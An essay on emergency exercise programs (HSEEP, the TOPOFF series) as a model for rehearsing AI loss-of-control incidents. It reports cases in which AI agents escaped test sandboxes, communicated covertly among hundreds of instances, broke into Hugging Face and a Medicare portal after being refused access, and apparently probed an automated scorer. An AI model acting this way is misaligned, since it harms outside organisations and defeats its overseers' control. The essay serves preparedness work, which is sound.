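# Standing National Exercise Programs as a Model for AI Crisis Preparedness

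## Exercise programs and the AI emergency they would rehearse

In an emergency exercise, officials, company staff or rescue crews work through their response to an invented disaster, such as a hurricane, a bomb or a new strain of influenza, while observers note what goes well and what goes wrong. Governments have held such exercises for decades, and some industries hold their own. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into outside organisations' systems several times, though no one had directed them to. These break-ins give planners a concrete reason to ask whether AI emergencies need similar exercises.

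In a tabletop exercise, officials sit in a room and talk through their decisions in a scenario. A functional exercise rehearses coordination and command in real time, but planners simulate everything in the field, so a dispatcher may order forty ambulances without any of them moving. A full-scale exercise includes real field operations, such as sending out the ambulances. Each type costs more and takes more preparation than the one before, so planners usually start with discussion, which can reveal that two agencies each thought the other was in charge without deploying any vehicles.

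Players respond to the scenario as they would in their real jobs. Controllers run the exercise, stand in for the outside world and keep the play useful and safe. They do this largely through injects, which are pieces of scenario information that prompt the players to act, such as a phone call from a hospital or a news report. A master list sets when each inject arrives. Evaluators observe the players and judge their performance against criteria the planners set beforehand. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which records strengths and failures, and an improvement plan, which gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline.

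An organization does not need government authority to hold a single exercise. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre, held Clade X, a tabletop exercise about a fictional pathogen. The centre could invite people to take part, but it could not require agencies to attend or to change anything afterwards.

An exercise program adds four things. It has a mandate, such as a law or a licence condition, that specifies who must hold the exercises and sometimes who must attend. It has a calendar, so that exercises take place even in years when nobody is worried. US law, for example, requires FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, to hold a National Level Exercise at least every two years. It has a common method, so that evaluators can compare a port in one year with a hospital in another. The standard American method is the Homeland Security Exercise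 and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Finally, somebody tracks the findings and checks before the next exercise which corrections the people responsible have made, because otherwise an agency can keep finding the same fault, such as a broken radio link.

### What "loss of control" means

The AI emergency these exercises would rehearse is loss of control, which means that nobody controls a general-purpose AI system (or several of them) any longer, and that winning control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". This definition, which has the broadest international backing, comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts produced the report under a mandate from the nations that attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. *AI Loss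 of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes the definition and builds on it.

Both conditions have to hold. A system that misbehaves for an hour until an engineer switches it off may meet the first condition, but it does not meet the second.

The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters a great deal for planning. Where recovery is extremely costly, people can still win back control, at a price that in Gruetzemacher's scheme runs from isolating networks up to shutting off power supplies. A response plan then has a purpose: contain the system, eliminate it, rebuild. Where recovery is impossible there is no response to plan, and he puts the effort beforehand, into hardening infrastructure so that a loss that would have been final becomes merely ruinous. (Final need not mean extinction, he adds, but whatever future follows is locked in.)

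An exercise designer can draw the line in the same place. Players can practise containing a system while containment is still possible. If the scenario makes the loss of control irreversible, they have nothing to do after that point, although the exercise could still show them which earlier decision made recovery impossible.

The definition gives no figure for "extremely". In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control more loosely, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under this definition, an incident can qualify long before anyone knows what recovery will cost. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger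 an emergency response. A tabletop exercise soon raises that question, because at some inject a player must decide whether to declare an emergency.

How likely any of this is remains in dispute. According to ASIS International's summary, the international report published in February found that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about. Computer Weekly reported that it also judged AI systems not yet able to cause a loss of control, and found that the evidence did not show when or how that might change. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said of the company's own models that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

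### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving agents difficult security tasks inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026, agents under such a test got out of isolation, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

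METR, which evaluates AI models, described the scale of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined in. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

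Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, that the company did not know which model the system used, and that it had told law enforcement. The disclosure also described a problem that few planners would have thought to write into a scenario. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the analysis with an openly available model on their own machines.

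The events that followed at OpenAI, as dated in the technical report it published in August, resemble an exercise's inject list. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff saw no link to the intrusion. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

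Warning signs had appeared by late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and the responders took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have brought an earlier response. It estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

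Tabletop exercises are meant to rehearse decisions like the one on 27 June, when someone with partial information had to choose whether to halt expensive work. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company can learn whether tired staff follow such a rule on a Saturday night either from an exercise or from a real incident.

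OpenAI did regain control. It stopped the test, rebuilt the compromised systems and had shut down the model family's known workloads by 23 July, although one more copy turned up on 29 July. The consequences included delayed research and a pause in some training. These were real losses, but hardly "extremely costly" in the international report's sense. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", which seems about right, though it arguably already counts under the RAND definition.

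### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia did less damage and took far longer to surface. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The system had denied the agent's requests, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it. The portal holds aggregated figures and no individual claims or medical histories, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

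The access took place before dawn on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Nobody in the Australian government noticed. OpenAI's security team had it on record by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs, and told the government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it spent those last four weeks "validating and investigating the facts".

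The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces its path using emails and text messages. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 in the morning to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message during a daily sweep the following afternoon, a Friday. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, 15 September. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security authority, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

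The table counts days from the first day of access in each case.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | 20 July (day 9) | by 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI tells the affected body | 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Affected body becomes aware | by 16 July (day 5), by its own detection | 11 September (day 84), from OpenAI's email |
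| Public learns of the break-in | 16 July (day 5); of OpenAI's part, 21 July (day 10) | 24 September (day 97) |

An exercise could plausibly have shortened some of these delays but not others. One inexpensive inject, an email to a public mailbox, would have shown Services Australia how long a serious warning takes to reach a minister. It would not have shortened the eight weeks in which OpenAI itself did not know, which would have required better monitoring. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, although they took up most of the lost time in both incidents.

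### Five questions for every program

Existing exercise programs differ in hazard, size and legal basis, but they can be compared by asking five questions: who must take part, who writes the scenario, who judges performance, what happens to the findings, and what the public sees.

Whether participation is compulsory matters, because an organisation that expects to do badly can stay out of a voluntary exercise. For AI, the essential participants are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. For at least four weeks after 12 August, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and the Australian government did not, so an exercise with only officials would have left out the only party with anything to report.

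The scenario writer decides which failures an exercise includes. Insiders know their systems best, but they share the blind spots of the people who built them. Before July, OpenAI's staff would probably not have written a scenario in which hundreds of supposedly isolated agents divided the work of a break-in.

The METR inquiry illustrates how hard it is to judge from outside. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period under review, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. Even so, the inquiry produced a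 different explanation of why the models broke in. OpenAI (2026) first said publicly that they were after test solutions, but METR concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Findings need an owner, a deadline and someone who checks that they are acted on. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI's 30-minute rule began as a promise the company made about its own conduct.

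Players who expect to read about their mistakes in a newspaper have a reason to hide them, but if a program publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone fixed anything. The hour-by-hour account of the Medicare warning exists because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament on 23 November.

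## How HSEEP designs and evaluates an exercise

Through the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), FEMA publishes doctrine, templates and a training course that cities, hospitals, state agencies and companies apply to exercises they organise themselves. The program holds no exercises of its own. The current doctrine, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), replaced a 2013 edition. FEMA's policy is to review the doctrine every six years or as needed, so a review was due in early 2026, but FEMA's website gives February 2020 as the date of the latest revision.

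The HSEEP guidance used to fill several volumes. FEMA's *HSEEP Revision Fact Sheet* (2012) announced that the agency would merge most of them, align the text with a 2011 presidential directive on national preparedness, and emphasise "flexibility rather than compliance". As a result, planners may adapt nearly every part of the method. A village fire department can use it, and so could an AI company. However, two exercises that follow HSEEP may have very little in common.

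### From a multi-year plan to a single exercise

Planners begin by drawing up a schedule for several years ahead, before choosing any scenario. Senior leaders set the priorities. A workshop then brings together emergency responders, people who control budgets, and representatives of businesses, hospitals and community groups. They review threat assessments, new equipment, grant and regulatory requirements, and unfinished corrective actions from earlier exercises and real incidents. The workshop produces the integrated preparedness plan, which schedules training and equipment purchases alongside exercises. A single schedule also keeps several agencies from asking the same ambulance crews to take part in exercises in the same month.

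FEMA sorts exercises into seven types, four of which are discussions. In a seminar, presenters explain a plan or a law and the audience mostly listens. In a workshop, participants write a document, such as a draft procedure or an agreement between agencies. A tabletop exercise then tests that procedure against a scenario. In a game, people (often in rival teams) make decisions under set rules and see the consequences, which suits "what if" questions.

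The other three types, drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, take place in real time. A drill tests a single function in one organisation, for example whether the night shift can reach the duty officer.

The order matters because each type of exercise relies on work done in the simpler ones. A drill needs a written procedure, which is probably written in a workshop. A full-scale exercise tests how several organisations carry out plans they have already discussed and tried on a smaller scale. FEMA also allows for returning to a simpler type. In the doctrine's sample corrective action, an exercise has exposed confusion among agencies that respond to chemical spills, and the remedy is a seminar.

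Exercises for AI loss of control would probably start low on this scale. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and players cannot drill a procedure that has not been written.

Each exercise then goes through up to five planning meetings:

- The concept and objectives meeting settles the scope, the objectives and who will play.
- The initial planning meeting refines the objectives and decides what the evaluators will measure.
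- The midterm meeting works out the scenario's timeline.
- A separate meeting, for exercises in real time, builds the master scenario events list, the schedule of injects.
- The final meeting approves the documents, after which planners should make no major changes.

Small exercises can merge or drop some of these. The planning team consists of people from the participating organisations and any outside specialists it needs, so the players' colleagues usually write the scenario. Planners do not normally play, because they know the scenario in advance. HSEEP does not compel anyone to attend, and participating organisations agree in writing how much they will take part.

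### One objective, worked through

Suppose a government requires frontier developers to report within two hours when a model has acted outside its authorized environment, and one developer wants to know whether its staff could meet the deadline. Its planners choose a functional exercise.

They write the objective before the scenario. FEMA wants objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The doctrine's sample has the staff of a fictional city warn the public of a chemical spill within 15 minutes, using the city's alert system and following its emergency plan. The developer's planners write:

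> Within two hours of the first internal alert that a model has acted outside its authorized environment, on-call staff notify the government's duty officer, following the company's incident plan.

Next, planners prepare an exercise evaluation guide, the form on which evaluators record what they see. It centres on a capability target, a performance threshold the organisation sets for itself. A target combines a task, an impact (the size of the problem) and a timeframe. Here it might read: "Within two hours of the first alert, notify the government of unauthorized activity by one model in up to three outside systems." Planners assign the target to one of 32 national functions called core capabilities, such as operational coordination, though FEMA lets organisations that do not use that list substitute their own.

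Critical tasks are the specific actions that together meet the target. Planners usually take them from the organisation's existing procedures. The developer's planners list four:

1. The on-call engineer passes the alert to the incident lead.
2. The incident lead decides whether the company must notify the government.
3. A named officer reaches the duty officer by telephone, or by a backup channel if the telephone fails.
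4. The notice identifies the model, the systems it reached and whether it is still running, and says what the company does not yet know.

The master scenario events list turns this into an afternoon's play. Besides ordinary injects, it lists expected actions, which the planners think the players will take, and contingency injects, which controllers use only if the players miss an expected step. Controllers play the outside world from a simulation cell, a room with telephones and email accounts. An extract from the invented list:

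| Time | Entry | Content | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Inject | A monitoring alert: an agent under test is reaching the internet from a sandbox that has no permitted connection | Engineer informs the incident lead |
| 14:40 | Inject | A hosting company telephones: someone is using stolen passwords from the developer's network | Incident lead connects the call with the alert |
| 15:15 | Contingency inject | A company lawyer asks whether anyone has told the government | Incident lead decides on notification |
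| 16:00 | Expected action | The duty officer has the notice | None (deadline) |

In one possible run of the exercise, the engineer informs the incident lead at 14:12, and by 14:50 the lead has connected the hosting company's call with the alert. She spends the next two hours working out which model was responsible. When the lawyer's question arrives, she answers that the company's plan requires notice of a "confirmed" incident, and this one is not confirmed yet. At 17:05 an officer calls the duty officer with an accurate and complete account, 65 minutes after the deadline.

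### The four ratings

The template for the evaluation form, FEMA's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013), offers evaluators four ratings, each with a written definition.

- **Performed without challenges (P):** the players achieved the objective without harming other activities, adding to health or safety risks, or departing from plans, regulations and laws.
- **Performed with some challenges (S):** the definition is the same, except that the evaluator also found ways to work more effectively or efficiently.
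- **Performed with major challenges (M):** the players still achieved the objective, but they got in the way of other activities, added risks or departed from the plan or the law.
- **Unable to be performed (U):** the players did not achieve the objective.

Only a U rating means failure. A reader who sees "major challenges" in a summary could easily think the players failed, when by definition they achieved the objective. P and S are also hard to tell apart, since an attentive evaluator can nearly always think of something to improve.

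On a strict reading, the developer gets a U because the two-hour limit was part of the objective. An evaluator who cared more about content might argue for an M because the government received a full account the same afternoon. The staff could even claim an S because they followed the company's plan exactly. The form has a column for notes and an explanation beside each rating, and here the notes are more useful than the rating. They would show that the notice took three hours and five minutes, most of it spent waiting for confirmation.

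### From the debrief to the improvement plan

As soon as play ends, players meet for a "hotwash", where a facilitator asks what went well and what didn't. Controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief to compare what they saw. The evaluators then reconstruct the timeline from notes, records and interviews, compare it with what should have happened, and repeatedly ask why to look for the root cause of each gap. In the invented case, the notice was late because the incident lead waited. She waited because the plan said "confirmed" without defining the word. The definition was missing because the plan's writers had copied the word from a rule for ordinary data breaches.

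The after-action report sorts observations into strengths and areas for improvement, and each observation should include the issue, the analysis and the effect. The developer's report would list the engineer's quick escalation and the quality of the notice as strengths, and the undefined word as an area for improvement.

A draft of the after-action report goes to the participating organisations, where senior leaders confirm the findings. At an after-action meeting, the participants try to reach a final consensus on the findings, the corrective actions, the deadlines and who is responsible for each action. Under FEMA's doctrine, the finished report goes to planners, participants and other stakeholders "as appropriate", so the host decides whether to publish it. The host may issue a press release before an exercise, but without details that would reveal the scenario.

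The participating organisations write their own corrective actions. According to FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2021), evaluators may help but are not responsible for this, and each action should as far as possible have one owner with one named contact. The course manual also warns that a new policy does not close a gap unless training, equipment and a drill follow from it. The developer's improvement plan might therefore read:

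> Within 30 days, the head of security will amend the incident plan so that the two-hour clock starts at the first alert, unless staff have already shown the alert to be false. On-call staff will train on the change within 60 days. An unannounced drill within 90 days will test it.

The amendment's drawback is that the government will now receive some notices about alerts that turn out to be harmless. A later exercise could test whether the duty officer can handle them.

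FEMA expects organisations to track each corrective action until they complete it, and to set up their own system for checking that the change worked. If the developer's head of security leaves and nobody takes over the action, people outside the company may never notice.

### Why organisations use it

Grants are a large part of why state and local governments follow HSEEP. The course manual notes that FEMA's grant requirements now use the phrase "consistent with HSEEP" instead of "HSEEP compliant". In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, FEMA asked for comments on extending three standard forms: the after-action report with its improvement plan, the integrated preparedness plan, and a request for support from the National Exercise Program. Certain FEMA grant programs require recipients to submit this information. FEMA estimates that 253 state,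 local and tribal governments send in 471 responses a year and spend 14,458 hours on them, about 31 hours each.

Harvard School of Public Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercise Evaluation Toolkit* notes that some agencies may hold exercises to satisfy funding or accreditation requirements. An agency that does so has little reason to choose a hard objective.

Shared forms also spread HSEEP's method. NASEMSO, the association of state emergency medical services officials, used federal health grant money to publish evaluation guides on the HSEEP form. Slides from a workshop for planners at the University of Rochester Medical Center describe the evaluation guides and the number of meetings as flexible, but the after-action report template as having "NO flexibility". Planners there had to use the April 2013 version unchanged. The report's layout may well be the most uniform part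 of HSEEP exercises.

FEMA has little leverage over frontier AI developers because they do not depend on preparedness grants. HSEEP is open to private organisations, so developers could adopt it voluntarily, but a government that wanted to require it would need another means, such as a law or a contract.

### How much a rating is worth

The host of an HSEEP exercise largely sets its own test. FEMA's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) tells planners to draw targets and tasks from their own plans, known gaps and past reports. The leader of the planning team appoints the lead evaluator, who recruits the others. The participants then help to settle the findings at the after-action meeting. A developer that promised to notify the government "once it has validated the facts" could take as long in an exercise as OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach, four weeks or more, and still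 give itself the top rating, P.

There are good reasons to leave the choice to the host. A target that would stretch a village would be trivial for New York, and hosts know best what their plans commit them to. FEMA also wants targets to come from a risk assessment such as THIRA. A host can invite outside evaluators, and a regulator that required the exercise could set the objective and send its own evaluators. HSEEP is also mainly a tool for learning. Evaluators observe without attributing mistakes to individuals, and *Exercise Evaluation Guide (EEG) Template* (Miller, 2024) states that they do not evaluate individual players. These points make a convincing case for HSEEP as a way for an organisation to find its own faults, but a weak one if a government wants assurance that a company can meet a legal deadline, because then the company should not choose the deadline or the evaluators.

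Judgment is harder to remove, as the M-or-U argument over the late notice suggests. Written definitions limit it, evaluators are supposed to know the field they observe, and a timeframe lets them settle part of the question by checking the time. This works well for notification but less well for judging whether the incident lead made a sound decision at 15:15 on the facts she had, and decisions like hers would matter most in a loss-of-control exercise.

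Comparing scores between exercises is harder still, partly because organisations have altered the form. FEMA's version has one rating for each capability target, so the invented developer gets a single U. The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) has a rating for each critical task, so the same performance could receive three good ratings and one bad one. The guide from the Secure Community Network (2024), a security organisation for Jewish communities in North America, ends with an overall rating that averages points. If P earned four points and U earned one, an exercise with three targets rated P and one rated U for a missed notice to the government would average 3.25 out of 4.

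HSEEP is better suited to comparing an organisation with itself than with others. If the developer keeps its two-hour target and repeats the exercise next year, its managers can see whether the notice went out sooner, and FEMA recommends looking for such trends. Comparing two developers would require a shared form and someone to set the same target for both. If one allows itself two hours and the other a day, a U for the first and a P for the second give almost no indication of which would notify the government sooner.

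## The TOPOFF exercises, 2000 to 2007

Under HSEEP, each host decides who takes part in an exercise. The US government tried to decide this centrally in four exercises it held between 2000 and 2007. They were called TOPOFF, short for "top officials", and brought cabinet secretaries, governors and mayors into simulated terrorist attacks alongside thousands of firefighters, police officers and hospital staff.

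The idea came from Congress. In 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee observed that agencies practised for terrorism many times a year but that few of their top officials had ever fully taken part. It directed the Attorney General and the head of FEMA to hold an exercise in fiscal year 1999 with everyone who would manage the consequences of a real attack, and to hold it "without notice". (They missed the deadline by more than seven months.)

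By 1999, agencies had held more than 200 terrorism exercises, according to *Combating Terrorism*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But only about a third included state or local participants, and agencies had never rehearsed some of the complicated handovers of command between them. A deputy standing in for a governor can practise passing on messages, but can't show what the governor would decide about closing the roads out of a city or how long the decision would take.

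| Exercise | Simulated attacks | Players | Advance notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000, May 2000 | Plague in Denver; mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire | Over 6,500 | Hosts knew they would take part, but not when | Not given |
| TOPOFF 2, May 2003 | Radiological bomb in Seattle; plague in Chicago | 8,500, including Canadians | Date public; players had seen the scenario | About $16 million |
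| TOPOFF 3, April 2005 | Plague in New Jersey; mustard gas and a bomb in New London, Connecticut | Over 10,000, with linked exercises in Britain and Canada | Date announced | $21.5 million for the sponsoring office alone |
| TOPOFF 4, October 2007 | Radiological bombs in Portland, Phoenix and Guam | Over 100 organisations on the planning team, with partners from Canada, Britain and Australia | Two-year cycle of seminars and planning | Not given |

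The head counts come from *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS took over the series after 2003.

The cost figures are much less reliable. The same watchdog's earlier report, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005), itemises the $21.5 million, including about $13 million for the full-scale exercise and $2.5 million for a mock television news network. That total excludes what other participants spent. Connecticut used about $1 million of its federal grants and staff time worth another $1 million. The inspectors asked at least five federal departments for their costs, and two answered. The 2003 figure comes from a letter by Senator Joe Lieberman reprinted on Daily Kos, a political blog,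 so it is a rough guide at best.

### Plague in Denver

In the exercise's scenario, terrorists secretly sprayed plague bacteria in Denver's performing arts centre on 17 May 2000, and imaginary patients with coughs and high fevers began to arrive at the city's hospitals on 20 May. Staff at three real hospitals took part, according to *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (2000), a commentary in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. Pneumonic plague, the form that attacks the lungs, spreads when patients cough, and it usually kills people who don't get antibiotics within about a day of falling ill. The players had therefore lost much of the time they had to treat patients before they knew there was an attack.

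On the first day, state and federal laboratories quickly identified plague and traced it to the arts centre. By the second day, according to The New Republic's *Under Control* (2001), there were nearly 800 cases and 123 deaths, and the players were losing control. The exercise ended on 23 May with more than 2,000 cases, hundreds of them caught from other people.

*A Plague on Your City* (Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole, 2001) describes what went wrong on the medical side. Players could not tell who was in charge. A terrorist outbreak is at once an epidemic, a disaster and a crime, so health officials, the governor, FEMA and the FBI each had some claim to lead. Without a clear leader, officials took the hardest questions to large conference calls. Decisions were slow, because a call with dozens of agencies and nobody with the authority to end it tends to go on until everybody agrees or gives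 up.

The most urgent of those questions was how to distribute antibiotics. The federal government could send drugs from a national stockpile, but someone still had to decide, for example, whether nurses or the families of the sick should get the first doses. Bulk supplies also had to be divided into individual courses and handed out to frightened people. Players in Denver struggled both to set priorities and to get the drugs to those who needed them. Meanwhile, simulated patients overwhelmed the hospitals. Crowded waiting rooms spread a contagious disease, which brings in still more patients.

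These findings deserve more weight than the death toll because the confusion over authority and the slow calls came from the players, while the planners' assumptions about how plague spreads largely determined the number of cases.

Portsmouth's half of the exercise left a smaller record. The National Response Team, the federal group that coordinates responses to oil and chemical spills, drew on separate debriefings held over about three weeks for its *TOPOFF 2000 After-Action Report*. The team took care not to override what individual agencies had submitted, so the report added to their accounts without replacing them.

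### Chicago, Seattle and New Jersey

Planners used plague again in Chicago in 2003, which allows a rough comparison with Denver. This time 64 hospitals took part. According to the government's public summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), officials successfully requested, received and handed out the stockpile's drugs. That looks like progress, though the city was different and its players had prepared through a series of seminars. Deciding who should get drugs first was still hard, and neighbouring jurisdictions gave the public conflicting advice about who should seek treatment and where the terrorists had released the plague.

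Hospitals found a communications problem that a tabletop exercise would probably have missed. They reported their free beds and supplies by telephone and fax, and the volume of calls overwhelmed the system. In at least one place, three amateur radio operators had to keep communications going. Sending a fax to all hospitals could take two hours. Staff copied figures by hand onto a form and faxed it to a collection point, where other staff copied them onto another form before typing them into a computer. Hospitals also ran short of isolation rooms and put patients in lobbies and conference rooms. These problems arose even though the exercise ended before half of the infected had shown symptoms.

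The simulated bomb in Seattle scattered radioactive material, and several agencies measured the contamination separately. Three counties, the city, the state, the FBI and FEMA each opened an emergency operations centre. The National Response Team concluded that this slowed decisions considerably, because the people collecting and assessing data were in different places. DHS was only ten weeks old. In the exercise, its secretary raised the national terrorism alert to red, the highest of five levels, which no one had done before, even in an exercise. Many agencies did not know what red required them to do.

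In January 2005, three months before the exercise, DHS released the National Response Plan, which was meant to settle who does what. The DHS Office of Inspector General found a "fundamental lack of understanding" of the plan and its companion system at every level of government, and some players went back to the old plans. Players also confused two federal leaders with similar titles. The principal federal official represents the Secretary of Homeland Security on the scene but can't give orders to other federal officials. The federal coordinating officer, whom the President appoints, can direct agencies to send people and supplies. The federal government also sent New Jersey a mobile hospital facility with 10,000 beds that the state had not asked for, could not staff and did not know how to pay for.

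### Findings that came back

The Department of Homeland Security published its *Top Officials 4 (TOPOFF 4) After Action Quick Look Report* (2007) a month after the last exercise. The report lists strengths, including a prompt, coordinated response to the explosions and good exchange of intelligence with Britain. It also lists faults similar to those described in earlier reports.

| Problem | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
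|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear command | Many command posts and liaison officers | Even more teams and command posts | Confusion between two federal leaders | Several "unified" commands at once |
| Terrorism alert levels | No colour system yet | Agencies unsure what red requires | Still unclear | Still unclear |
| Requests for federal help | Not recorded | Confusion over how to request the drug stockpile | State requests bypass the federal leaders | Unfamiliar procedure causes delays |
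| Forecasts of how radiation spreads | No radiation | Limits of the forecasts not widely understood | No radiation | Officials struggle to interpret forecasts |

Some of this repetition is less damning than it looks. Different places hosted each exercise, so Oregon officials in 2007 may have been making for the first time a mistake that Washington state officials made in 2003. The federal government also kept changing its structures and plans, and people tend to make mistakes with a plan they received only a few months ago.

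Players in three exercises in a row did not understand the alert levels, a federal system that DHS ran throughout. A gap in the law also persisted. In 2003 Illinois asked for a major disaster declaration, which brings the most federal money, but FEMA held that a biological attack did not qualify. Two years later neither the law nor FEMA's reading of it had changed, and participants raised the problem again.

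The inspectors explained that nobody was responsible for fixing the problems. Until 2007 no rule required a corrective action plan after a TOPOFF exercise. The report on the 2005 exercise described agencies' problems and encouraged them to improve. Each agency could fix its own procedures but could not order another to act, and the worst problems involved more than one agency. The office that ran the exercises correctly argued that it had no authority over matters like the alert levels. In 2005 the inspectors recommended a system to track each issue until it was resolved. FEMA began one in 2007, but in March 2009 the DHS Office of Inspector General found that the system contained no updates on any corrective action.

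### Were the exercises a show?

Exercises that are scripted and announced long beforehand can seem artificial, and some evidence from TOPOFF supports this criticism. In Seattle, many rescuers knew that the bomb was radioactive before they had measured anything. In 2005, participants complained that large federal teams arrived far too early. In a real attack, the federal field offices would have taken six or seven days to open. State planners said the organisers had bent the scenario so that the military could take part, since the law requires states to exhaust their own resources before troops come in, and the attacks would not have done that. For a month before the attacks, intelligence analysts worked on clues about a fictional terrorist network, including photographs and driving licence numbers. They identified acts they could have prevented, but the attacks went ahead on 4 April as planned.

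The organisers reply that an exercise on this scale cannot work any other way. Hospitals have real patients, and pulling ambulances from several cities without warning would put people at risk. The FBI objected that broad no-notice exercises disrupt an agency's daily work, and that the main purpose should be to train people in managing a crisis. The preparation is also valuable in itself. Planning in Seattle took more than a year, and the University of Washington School of Public Health (2003) reported that it brought together leaders who had never worked with one another and who stayed in touch afterwards. Lieberman's letter complained that the government was keeping the lessons to itself, which suggests that the exercises were more than a show.

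Much of the dispute comes from conflating three things: knowing the date, knowing the scenario, and having a script for one's own decisions. Portsmouth, a city of 25,000, learned in September that it would take part but not when. *Drill tests response to terrorism*, in American City & County, describes how the city's planners arranged help from more than 40 sources in three states, telling them that Portsmouth might need a fire engine on some unknown day. The city therefore had some notice even of the "no-notice" exercise, but not the date, so a large exercise can evidently run with its date kept secret. None of the four exercises scripted officials' decisions, which is why they kept producing embarrassing results.

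The exercises were therefore more than a show, though the criticism is partly right. An announced exercise can reveal that two officials both think they are in charge, but it makes people seem quicker to notice an attack and send help than they would be in a real one. An announced exercise about the Medicare breach would have started when OpenAI's email arrived, after most of the delay was over.

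### Who took part, who judged and who could read the results

Congress could require agencies to take part but could not make them enthusiastic. Federal departments had to join and pay for it from their ordinary budgets. Ten weeks before the 2007 exercise, the Secretary of Homeland Security was still writing to cabinet colleagues to ask them to name someone to the steering committee, and some had not done so by the time the exercise ended. States volunteered. Eight states and one territory applied for the 2005 exercise, each with a letter from the governor's office, and DHS chose two on condition that they paid their costs from federal preparedness grants. Top officials did take part, more steadily in 2003 than in 2000, and in 2005 two cabinet secretaries and both governors participated, though not continuously. Companies also joined voluntarily, and 156 private organisations took part in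 2005. They found that information from the government came slowly and lacked detail, and some worried about what would happen to their confidential data.

The sponsoring office controlled the scenario, and a contractor supplied the writers and researchers. By 2005 the office was working from a White House list of standard disasters. After 2007, committee members complained that the exercises served DHS's objectives too much, though their own departments' reluctance to send planners contributed to this.

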